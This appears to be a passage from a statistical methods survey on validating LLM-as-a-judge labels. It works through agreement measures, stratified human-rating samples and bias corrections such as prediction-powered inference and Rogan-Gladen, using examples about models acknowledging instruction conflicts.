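At least two people should code each response independently. Kochelka and colleagues have only one final label for each text, so we can't tell from their data how often two people would have agreed. That makes it harder to say how well a judge model should do.

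Simple percentages can make agreement on rare labels look much better than it is. Suppose two raters code 100 responses for acknowledgment.

| | Rater B flags | Rater B does not flag |
|---|---|---|
| **Rater A flags** | 2 | 4 |
| **Rater A does not flag** | 4 | 90 |

They agree on 92 responses. But each rater flags only 6%, so they would agree on most responses even if they flagged at random. The chance that both would flag a given response is 0.06 × 0.06, and the chance that neither would is 0.94 × 0.94, which together make 0.887. *Cohen's kappa* measures how much of the possible improvement over chance the raters achieved:

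kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.92 − 0.887) / (1 − 0.887) = 0.29

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. The value of 0.29 fits the table, where both raters flagged only two of the ten responses that either of them flagged.

Kappa also depends on how common the label is. If both raters had flagged the same 46 responses, neither had flagged another 46, and each rater alone had flagged 4 of the remaining 8, agreement would still be 92% but kappa would be 0.84. A sample chosen to include many acknowledgments can therefore produce a higher kappa than a random sample coded by the same people. Publishing all four counts lets readers check for this effect.

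The researchers need to decide how to handle disagreements between raters before seeing the results, because otherwise they could pick the rule that gives the result they want. In the first example, the share of responses with an acknowledgment is 2% if both raters must flag a response and 10% if one is enough. A third rater or a discussion can settle many cases, but the researchers should keep the original ratings, because agreement reached through discussion is little evidence of how clear the codebook is.

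### Responses with more than one defensible code

Sometimes both codes are reasonable, so a third rater cannot settle the disagreement. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) compares *forced-choice* ratings, where a rater picks one option, with *response-set* ratings, where a rater picks every option that could reasonably apply.

Raters forced to choose whether the remark "I've tried to respect both lengths" is an implicit acknowledgment might split evenly for two reasons. Half might be sure that it is and half that it isn't, which calls for a clearer rule. Or all of them might think either code is defensible and pick one at random, in which case the remark itself is ambiguous. An earlier version of the paper proves that forced-choice ratings can't distinguish such cases, even if raters never make careless errors, unless the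 options include "both are reasonable". That option is easy to add to the codebook.

Guerdan and colleagues also simulated how well researchers would choose among judge models using different kinds of human ratings. Collecting three ratings per item instead of one helped more than anything else they varied. One rating per item with the extra option worked as well as three without it. They assumed that all human raters make errors at the same rate and that judge models make none of these errors, so the exact trade-off may differ in practice. In the final version of the paper, they tested nine commercial models on 11 rating tasks. Judges chosen by their agreement with forced-choice ratings performed up to 31% worse than those chosen with response sets.

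### When a judge model can replace a rater

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) presents a test of whether a judge model represents a group of human raters as well as one of the group's own members does. High agreement with people doesn't settle whether the judge is good enough, because people also disagree with one another. The test needs at least three raters and between 50 and 100 items.

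The researcher leaves out one rater at a time. For each item, the researcher compares the judge's label and the left-out rater's label with the labels of the remaining raters. Whichever matches more of them wins, and a tie counts as a win for both. Suppose three raters label a response as flagged, flagged and silent, and the judge labels it as flagged. When the third rater is left out, the judge matches both remaining raters and the third rater matches neither, so the judge wins. When the first rater is left out, the judge and that rater each match one of the remaining two, so they tie.

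A statistical test then compares the judge with each rater who was left out. The judge can do slightly worse than the rater and still meet the standard, because a model costs less to use. It passes overall if it meets the standard for at least half of the raters.

When a label is rare, this basic version can approve a useless judge. If three raters agree completely that 3 of 100 responses contain an acknowledgment, a judge that never flags anything ties with every rater on 97 responses and loses on three. With a cost allowance of 10 percentage points, that three-point deficit is significantly smaller than the allowance, so the judge passes against all three raters without finding any acknowledgments. Calderon and colleagues propose a modification for imbalanced labels, which a study of spontaneous acknowledgments would need.

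A successor, *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026), handles this example better. It repeatedly draws at least three human labels for each item, replaces one with the judge's label, and compares agreement with and without the replacement. It measures agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance as kappa does but works with any number of raters. By default, the judge passes if the data show that the replacement increases disagreement by less than 10%. In the example, the judge that never flags anything would lower alpha from 1 to about 0.49 and fail.

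The newer test also doesn't require the same people to rate every item, so it suits studies such as Contreras's, in which 151 people rated six responses each. Omar and colleagues applied the test to 18 judge models on 20 datasets. The judges passed in 71 of 201 combinations, or in 95 when each used its best prompt, and whether they passed depended mainly on the task. A judge that works for one codebook may therefore fail with another.

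Omar and colleagues advise using the test only where human agreement is at least 0.2. The two raters in the earlier table would meet this minimum, with an alpha of 0.29, although they disagreed about eight of the ten responses that either flagged. For a label this rare, it would be better to improve the codebook before testing any judge.

### When judge models disagree

Lee and colleagues reported no human labels when choosing their judge. They had five models label 120 responses and picked DeepSeek-v3.2, which agreed with the majority of the other four on 84% of them (kappa = 0.79). This agreement shows that its labels were typical of the five models, but not that they were accurate. If all five tended to overlook quiet acknowledgments, they would agree on the wrong label for those responses.

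Of the five judges, Mistral Large labelled 47% of the responses as answering for each persona in turn, while the others labelled 18% to 24% that way. The average kappa between pairs of judges was 0.72 for explicit statements of conflict and 0.67 for any mention of tension. After relabelling the full set with a second judge, Lee and colleagues described the acknowledgment labels as "more judge-sensitive" and used the second set only to check how models had resolved the conflicts. Their finding that models explicitly acknowledged a conflict in 22% of ordinary tasks is therefore less reliable than their finding that models often took one side.

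The choice of judge could have changed the main conclusion of the study by Kochelka and colleagues. To find out whether models are less faithful to facts they don't believe, they also asked each model to classify the facts as true, false or fictional. The table shows how often two judges found invented information in the texts written by the largest models.

| How the writing model classified the facts | Kimi K3 | DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview |
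|---|---|---|
| True | 0.6% | 3.2% |
| False | 0.7% | 10.7% |

According to DeepSeek, the models invented information roughly three times as often when they thought the facts were false, but according to Kimi, this made almost no difference.

Kimi's faithfulness scores agreed with human scores more closely than DeepSeek's did. On 540 texts, Kimi had a weighted kappa of 0.71 and DeepSeek 0.56, on a measure of agreement that penalises large disagreements more than small ones. On another 108 texts, Kimi stayed at 0.71, while DeepSeek fell to 0.35. Kochelka and colleagues had adjusted the judges' prompt by running DeepSeek on the first 540 texts, which probably explains its higher figure on them. Researchers should always do a final check of a judge on responses that nobody used to write its prompt. The human ratings covered faithfulness scores but not the labels for invented information, so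 they don't confirm Kimi's figure of 0.7%.

Kimi scored texts higher than people did, by 0.35 points when the texts were based on true facts but by only 0.16 points when the facts were false. This 0.19-point difference is almost four times the 0.049-point drop in Kimi's scores when the facts were false, so the judge's bias may explain the entire drop. Kochelka and colleagues measured the bias on a sample with unusually many poor texts, and it could be smaller in the full set.

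Similarly, a judge in a study of instruction conflicts might recognize acknowledgments more easily in one model's style than in another's. Its overall agreement with people would not reveal this, so people have to rate enough responses from each group in the study to show whether the judge's errors differ between groups.

### Choosing the responses

A simple random sample wastes much of the raters' time when acknowledgments are rare. In the test of six instruction conflicts by Geng and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Sonnet acknowledged the conflict in 32 of its 1,200 responses, so a random sample of 200 would contain about five acknowledgments. Rating only the responses the judge flagged seems more efficient, but it can't show how many acknowledgments the judge missed.

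Suppose a judge flags 500 of 10,000 responses, and human raters confirm 450 of the 500. The table gives two situations consistent with this result.

| | No missed acknowledgments | Many missed acknowledgments |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed among the 500 flagged | 450 | 450 |
| Present among the 9,500 silent | 0 | 475 |
| True share of responses with an acknowledgment | 4.5% | 9.25% |
| Share of acknowledgments the judge found | 100% | 49% |

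Raters need to read some of the unflagged responses, because they can't distinguish these two situations by checking only the 500 flagged ones, however carefully they do it. A random sample of 200 unflagged responses would include about ten acknowledgments in the second situation and none in the first. Even if raters found none in the sample, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.5%, which would mean roughly 140 missed acknowledgments.

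A *targeted sample* includes more of the informative responses while still giving every response a known chance of selection. The researcher first sorts responses into groups, called strata, one for each combination of the judge's label and the model's action. Here is one possible plan for 2,000 responses. It counts any response that stops to ask about the conflict as flagged.

| Judge's label | Model's action | Responses | Chance of selection | Responses rated |
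|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | Followed the system message | 60 | 1 in 2 | 30 |
| Flagged | Stopped to ask | 40 | 1 in 2 | 20 |
| Flagged | Did neither | 100 | All | 100 |
| Silent | Followed the system message | 600 | 1 in 5 | 120 |
| Silent | Did not follow it | 1,200 | 1 in 12 | 100 |

Under the plan, raters see a larger share of the responses in strata where report and act don't match, because wrong labels there would distort a study's conclusions the most. Responses that flag the conflict and then ignore the system message are the main evidence for reporting without control, and those that silently follow it may show control without a report.

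Responses on which two judge models disagree also deserve extra ratings. They can form their own strata, so that their chance of selection is still known. If a researcher instead picks responses because they look interesting, their chance of selection is unknown, and the ratings can't be used to estimate rates for the full set.

Disagreements also help find gaps in the codebook. Kimi and DeepSeek gave opposite extreme scores to 3,337 of the 102,492 texts in the study by Kochelka and colleagues. About 80% of these were in Upper Sorbian, a minority language spoken in Germany, and many of the disagreements were about whether to fail a text for being in the wrong language or for leaving the facts in their original data format. A clearer rule could settle many such cases.

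Rating only the disagreements would miss errors that both judges make. Both gave the top score to 70% of all texts, and human raters would have seen none of these. The sample therefore has to include a random share of every stratum, even the large ones that seem uninteresting. Raters should see the responses in random order, without knowing which stratum each comes from. Otherwise they may look harder for acknowledgments in some responses than in others.

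Using one judge's labels to choose which responses people rate can also make that judge look worse than other judges. Kochelka and colleagues used DeepSeek's first scores to find enough poor texts for people to rate. This would have brought in many good texts that DeepSeek had wrongly marked down, but not those that Kimi had wrongly marked down, so part of the gap between the two judges may come from the sampling. Weighting the ratings can correct for this, because each text's chance of selection is known in a targeted sample.

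## Correcting a judge model's figures with a small human sample

When every response in a targeted sample had a known chance of selection, the human ratings can correct the judge model's figure for the full set. Suppose the judge flags 440 of 2,000 responses (22%) as acknowledging a conflict. People rate a random 150 of the flagged responses and confirm 120 (80%). They also rate a random 150 of the 1,560 unflagged responses and find an acknowledgment in 15 (10%).

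This design is older than language models. *The Cost-Effectiveness of Reclassification Sampling for Prevalence Estimation* (Bekmetjev, VanBruggen and colleagues, 2012) describes it as two-phase sampling, in which an imperfect classifier labels everything and a trusted one labels a subset.

### Weighting the ratings

People found acknowledgments in 135 of the 300 responses they rated, or 45%. As an estimate for the full set, this is far too high, because half of the rated responses were flagged, compared with 22% of all responses. The remedy is to weight each group's rate by its share of the full set:

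0.22 × 0.80 + 0.78 × 0.10 = 0.254

The estimate is therefore 25.4%. In this calculation, each flagged response that was rated represents 440 / 150 = 2.9 responses, and each unflagged one represents 1,560 / 150 = 10.4.

The standard error is

√(0.22² × 0.80 × 0.20 / 150 + 0.78² × 0.10 × 0.90 / 150) = 0.020

so the 95% interval runs from about 21% to 29%. It includes the judge's own figure of 22%, which might suggest that the judge needed no correction. But its errors partly cancelled. An estimated 88 of its flags were wrong, and it missed an estimated 156 acknowledgments.

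### How to divide the ratings

Nearly nine-tenths of the variance (the square of the standard error) comes from the unflagged responses. Dividing the same 300 ratings differently would have given a more precise estimate. The best division makes each group's number of ratings proportional to its share of the full set multiplied by the standard deviation of its human labels, √(p(1 − p)), where p is the group's rate of acknowledgment.

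| Group | Share | Standard deviation | Product | Best number of ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 0.22 | 0.40 | 0.088 | 82 |
| Unflagged | 0.78 | 0.30 | 0.234 | 218 |

Ratings of flagged responses are slightly harder to predict, so each one removes a little more uncertainty about its group. But the unflagged group is 3.5 times as large, so an error in its rate moves the total 3.5 times as far. Rating 82 flagged and 218 unflagged responses, instead of splitting the 300 ratings equally, reduces the margin of error from 4.0 to 3.6 points. An equal split would need about 360 ratings to match that.

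Statisticians call this Neyman allocation. It depends on rates that are unknown before the rating starts, but a small pilot is usually enough to estimate them, because the exact split matters little. Dividing the ratings in proportion to group size, 66 and 234, would give a margin of 3.7 points.

The best split also depends on the question. Only the ratings of flagged items help estimate how often the judge's flags are right, and cutting them from 150 to 82 widens that estimate's margin of error from 6.4 to 8.7 points. In *Optimal Two‐Phase Sampling Designs for Generalized Raking Estimators*, Yang, Shepherd and colleagues (2026) study how to choose a sample when researchers want to estimate several quantities at once.

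### Starting from the judge's average

*Prediction-powered inference* reaches the same estimate by another route. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, begin with the average of the machine's labels and use the human labels to estimate how far off that average is. If an acknowledgment counts as 1 and its absence as 0, then

estimate = judge's average + weighted average of (human label − judge's label)

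People overruled the judge on 20% of the flagged responses, so the average difference for that group is −0.20. For the unflagged responses it is +0.10. The weighted average is 0.22 × (−0.20) + 0.78 × 0.10 = 0.034, and adding it to the judge's rate of 0.22 gives a corrected rate of 0.254.

The weights are essential here too. Without them, the average difference across the 300 ratings would be −0.05, and the "corrected" figure would be 17%, further from the true figure than the judge's own. The basic method of Angelopoulos and colleagues has no weights because it assumes that people rated a simple random sample.

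In this example, prediction-powered inference adds nothing to the weighted estimate, because dividing the sample by the judge's labels already uses all the information in them. It does help with a simple random sample. With 300 ratings, it cuts the margin of error from 4.9 points, the figure without the judge's labels, to about 4.4. Fisch and Maynez (2024) combine the method with strata in *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation*, and expect the largest gains where the judge's accuracy differs between strata. Strata based on the type of conflict, for example, could add information that the judge's labels lack.

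The method requires no assumptions about the judge's accuracy. *Revisiting inference after prediction* (2023) tested it separately and found that the method's intervals contained the true value as often as they should, while those of an earlier correction did so only under very strong assumptions.

### Corrected labels for every response

Comparing acknowledgment between groups of responses, or using it in a regression, requires more than a single corrected percentage. In *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023) use *design-based supervised learning* to give every response a corrected label. In its simplest form, the method keeps the judge's label for responses that humans didn't rate. For each rated response, it subtracts the judge's label from the human label, divides the difference by the response's chance of being selected for rating, and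 adds the result to the judge's label.

| Response | Number | Corrected label |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, unrated or confirmed | 410 | 1 |
| Flagged, overruled | 30 | 1 − 2.93 = −1.93 |
| Unflagged, unrated or confirmed | 1,545 | 0 |
| Unflagged, acknowledgment found | 15 | 0 + 10.4 = 10.4 |

The label of 10.4 stands in for acknowledgments that the judge missed among responses nobody rated, though it makes no sense as a label for one response. The 2,000 corrected labels add up to 508, or 25.4% again. The full method replaces the judge's label with a prediction of the human label, based on the judge's label and other features of the text. Even if that prediction is poor, the correction remains valid in large samples, because the researcher set each response's chance of being selected for human rating.

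Without the correction, results can be misleading even when the judge is good. In a simulation by Egami and colleagues, labels that were 90% accurate produced 95% confidence intervals that contained the true value only 40% of the time. They also estimated how common each category was in real sets of texts. On a set of 500 texts about misinformation, a language model's labels were 78% accurate, but the estimate based on them was off by 9 percentage points. Correcting the estimate with 100 human labels removed this bias. The typical error was then 4.3 points, compared with 5.0 for the human labels alone, so most of the improvement came from having the human labels.

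*Can Unconfident LLM Annotations Be Used for Confident Conclusions?* (Gligorić, Zrnic and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to get more from each human rating by favoring the texts that the model is least sure about. The model labels every text and gives the probability that its label is right. As human ratings come in, a second program learns to predict the model's errors from its stated confidence and adjusts each remaining text's chance of selection. Because these chances are known, weighting can still correct for the uneven selection.

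They tried this with GPT-4o on five quantities concerning politeness, views on global warming and political leaning. Five hundred human ratings chosen this way and combined with the model's labels were as informative as about 650 to 2,100 human ratings used alone. Their method also multiplies the model's contribution by a number between 0 and 1, which is smaller when the model's labels are unhelpful. Without this adjustment, adding the model's labels to randomly chosen human ratings in one politeness task was equivalent to losing about 17% of those ratings.

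The adjustment protects against bad labels but not against a bad choice of texts for people to rate. Gligorić and colleagues concede that if the model's stated confidence is a poor guide to its errors, the adjusted estimate can be less precise than one from human ratings alone. A judge's stated confidence therefore needs the same test as any other self-report before researchers use it to choose which responses people rate.

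Their results also show that a high kappa does not remove the need for correction. GPT-4o agreed with people best on headlines about global warming, with a kappa of 0.57, but this was the task where using its labels alone reversed a finding. Its labels implied that words such as "proven" were more common in headlines that treat warming as a serious concern, while the human labels showed the opposite.

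### Sensitivity and specificity

Rogan and Gladen published an older correction in 1978 for medical tests, which Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026) review in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*. It uses the judge's *sensitivity*, the share of real acknowledgments it flags, and its *specificity*, the share of other responses it leaves unflagged. The judge's flags are a mixture of real acknowledgments and false alarms:

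judge's share = sensitivity × true share + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true share)

Solving for the true share gives

true share = (judge's share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, the weighted ratings imply that the judge flagged 352 of 508 acknowledgments, a sensitivity of 0.693, and left 1,404 of the other 1,492 responses unflagged, a specificity of 0.941. The formula then gives a corrected share of 0.161 / 0.634 = 0.254, as before. Without weights, the 300 ratings would give a sensitivity of 0.889, a specificity of 0.818 and a corrected share of only 0.054. The raw counts overstate sensitivity and understate specificity because the judge's label determined which responses people saw.

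The formula cannot be used when sensitivity and specificity add up to 1, because the judge then flags real acknowledgments and other responses equally often and the denominator is zero. Near that point, small errors in either rate cause large errors in the result. The formula can also give impossible answers, such as a negative prevalence. Edwards and colleagues apply it to a survey in which 12 of 225 pregnant participants (5.3%) tested positive for HIV. In a separate validation study, the rapid test gave a false positive for one of 32 people without HIV. The corrected prevalence is 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 points. One more false positive among those 32 people would have made the estimate negative.

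The corrected estimate can be less precise than one that ignores the judge. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, worked out when the correction gives a better estimate than using the same number of human ratings in a plain random sample. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be at least about 85%, even when the true share is near one half, where the correction helps most. None of the seven judges they tested on human preferences between chatbot answers was accurate enough, though one judge was accurate enough on an easier benchmark. The judge in our example isn't accurate enough either. With 300 random ratings and unlimited judge labels, the corrected estimate would have a margin of error of about 5.5 points, compared with 4.9 without the judge.

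The older formula has the advantage that it can still work when acknowledgments become more or less common. If the judge keeps the same sensitivity and specificity but only 10% of a new set of responses contain an acknowledgment, the judge flags 12.2% of the responses and the formula correctly returns 10%. Reusing the earlier prediction-powered adjustment of +3.4 points would give 15.6%. Lee, Zeng and colleagues recommend the older formula for this reason, but their argument assumes that the judge's two error rates stay the same. New models may phrase their acknowledgments differently, so the rates need checking on some of their responses.

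### When the judge's errors depend on what the model did

A judge's errors can also make report and act look linked when they are not. Suppose 20% of responses acknowledge the conflict, both among those that complied with the system message and among those that didn't. The judge has a specificity of 95% in both groups, but it catches 90% of acknowledgments in the responses that complied and only 60% in those that didn't, perhaps because responses that didn't comply tend to bury the remark in a closing note.

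| | Complied | Did not comply |
|---|---|---|
| True acknowledgment | 20% | 20% |
| Real acknowledgments flagged | 0.20 × 0.90 = 18% | 0.20 × 0.60 = 12% |
| False alarms | 0.80 × 0.05 = 4% | 0.80 × 0.05 = 4% |
| Judge's figure | 22% | 16% |

If the groups are the same size, models seem to comply in 58% of flagged responses and 48% of unflagged ones, although the true figure is 50% for both. Readers could not detect this error from the judge's overall accuracy, which is about 91%. Collecting more judge labels would only make the false link look more certain.

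Correcting both groups' figures with one pooled sensitivity widens the gap between them. With the average sensitivity of 75%, the Rogan–Gladen formula turns 22% and 16% into 24.3% and 15.7%, so the gap grows from 6 points to almost 9. With each group's own sensitivity, both corrected figures are 20%. Estimating a sensitivity for each group takes many more ratings than estimating a single overall figure. With 75 ratings in each of the four combinations of group and judge's label, the margin on the difference between groups would be about 6.7 points, which is too wide to exclude a gap of 6. Halving that margin would take about 1,200 ratings in total.

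*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found the same problem when comparing two models on biology questions. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the judge, Mistral Large, put Gemma 12.7 points behind because it was much worse at assessing Gemma's answers. Correcting both models' scores with the same judge error rates put Gemma 33 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero. Using separate error rates for each model in the Rogan–Gladen formula gave an interval from −64 to +53 points, too wide to be useful. A tuned version of prediction-powered inference correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 14.9 points instead of 4.8.

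Fiedler recommends reporting sensitivity plus specificity minus 1 for each model, and the difference between models, with confidence intervals for both. The value was 0.09 for Gemma, little better than guessing, and 0.38 for Qwen. Poor figures are a sign of problems, but good figures don't rule them out. On maths questions, for example, the difference was small enough to be chance, yet the shared correction still produced a gap between two models that were almost equally accurate. Fiedler also asks researchers to state which correction they used, whether the compared models shared it, and which sources of uncertainty their intervals include. A study of acknowledgment should report the same figures separately for responses that complied and those that didn't.

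### Repeated samples and small numbers of models

The margin of 4 points in the main example applies to those 2,000 responses. Usually, though, researchers want to know about prompts they didn't test. Suppose the responses are 20 samples from each of 100 prompts. Responses to the same prompt tend to be alike, so the 2,000 responses contain less information than 2,000 different prompts would. The *design effect*, which *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, takes from survey research, shows by how much this increases the variance:

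design effect = 1 + ρ × (responses per prompt − 1)

Here ρ is the correlation between responses to the same prompt. If it is 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 0.3 × 19 = 6.7, and the 2,000 responses are equivalent to about 300 independent ones. The margin for new prompts would be about 4.9 points even if people rated every response, and about 6 points if they rated only 300. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) found cases with Anthropic models in which allowing for related questions more than tripled the standard error.

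A practical way to calculate such an interval is to resample whole prompts, with all their responses, and repeat the full correction each time. The software library *evalci* (2026) resamples in this way. But this method works poorly with only a few prompts, and *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns that the usual intervals are unreliable with fewer than a few hundred data points. Collecting more responses per prompt doesn't solve this. *Silent Arbitration* collected thousands of responses but had only eight pairs of personas, so it is weak evidence about how models would handle other pairs.

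A study of six models can describe those six precisely, but any claim it makes about language models in general rests on a sample of six. According to *GYROval*, standard tests need about 50 independent units, and with 11 to 20 models they give false positives 8% to 12% of the time instead of the intended 5%. Cacioli's correlation across 20 models is at the top of that 11-to-20 range, and Contreras's across 25 is just above it.

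### When the human labels are wrong

All these corrections assume the human labels are correct. Noise in human ratings weakened the correlations in the questionnaire study, but here rating errors can also shift the estimate. Suppose the raters catch every acknowledgment but also mark 5% of the responses without one as containing one. About 7 of the 15 acknowledgments they found among the unflagged responses would then be mistakes, and each counts as 10.4 responses in the estimate. Correcting for such errors lowers the estimate from 25.4% to 21.5%, which is below the judge's figure.

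Raters' error rates can also vary with the difficulty of the case. *From Alarms to Probabilities*, a paper on faults in industrial machinery, applies the Rogan–Gladen formula to its human reviewers. In a blind test on hard cases, the reviewers raised false alarms 58% of the time. The paper therefore assumes a false-alarm rate of 5–10% for clear groups of recordings and 15–30% for the group with many hard cases, and reports how the results change across these ranges.

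Chew and Williams (2026), in *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels*, have an expert review some of the human ratings instead. They use the expert's decisions to correct the ratings, then use the corrected ratings to correct the judge's figures. When the ordinary ratings contained useful information, this reduced the typical error in their experiments by 10–17% compared with using only the expert's decisions.

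As with the choice of responses to rate, the expert can concentrate on the most informative cases as long as every rated response has a known chance of review. In the main example, the expert would do best to start with the 15 acknowledgments that the judge missed, because each has so much weight, but would also need to review some of the 135 responses that both the judge and the raters considered silent. The corrected figure still estimates what the expert would have decided under the codebook, so correction can't fix an unclear definition of acknowledgment.
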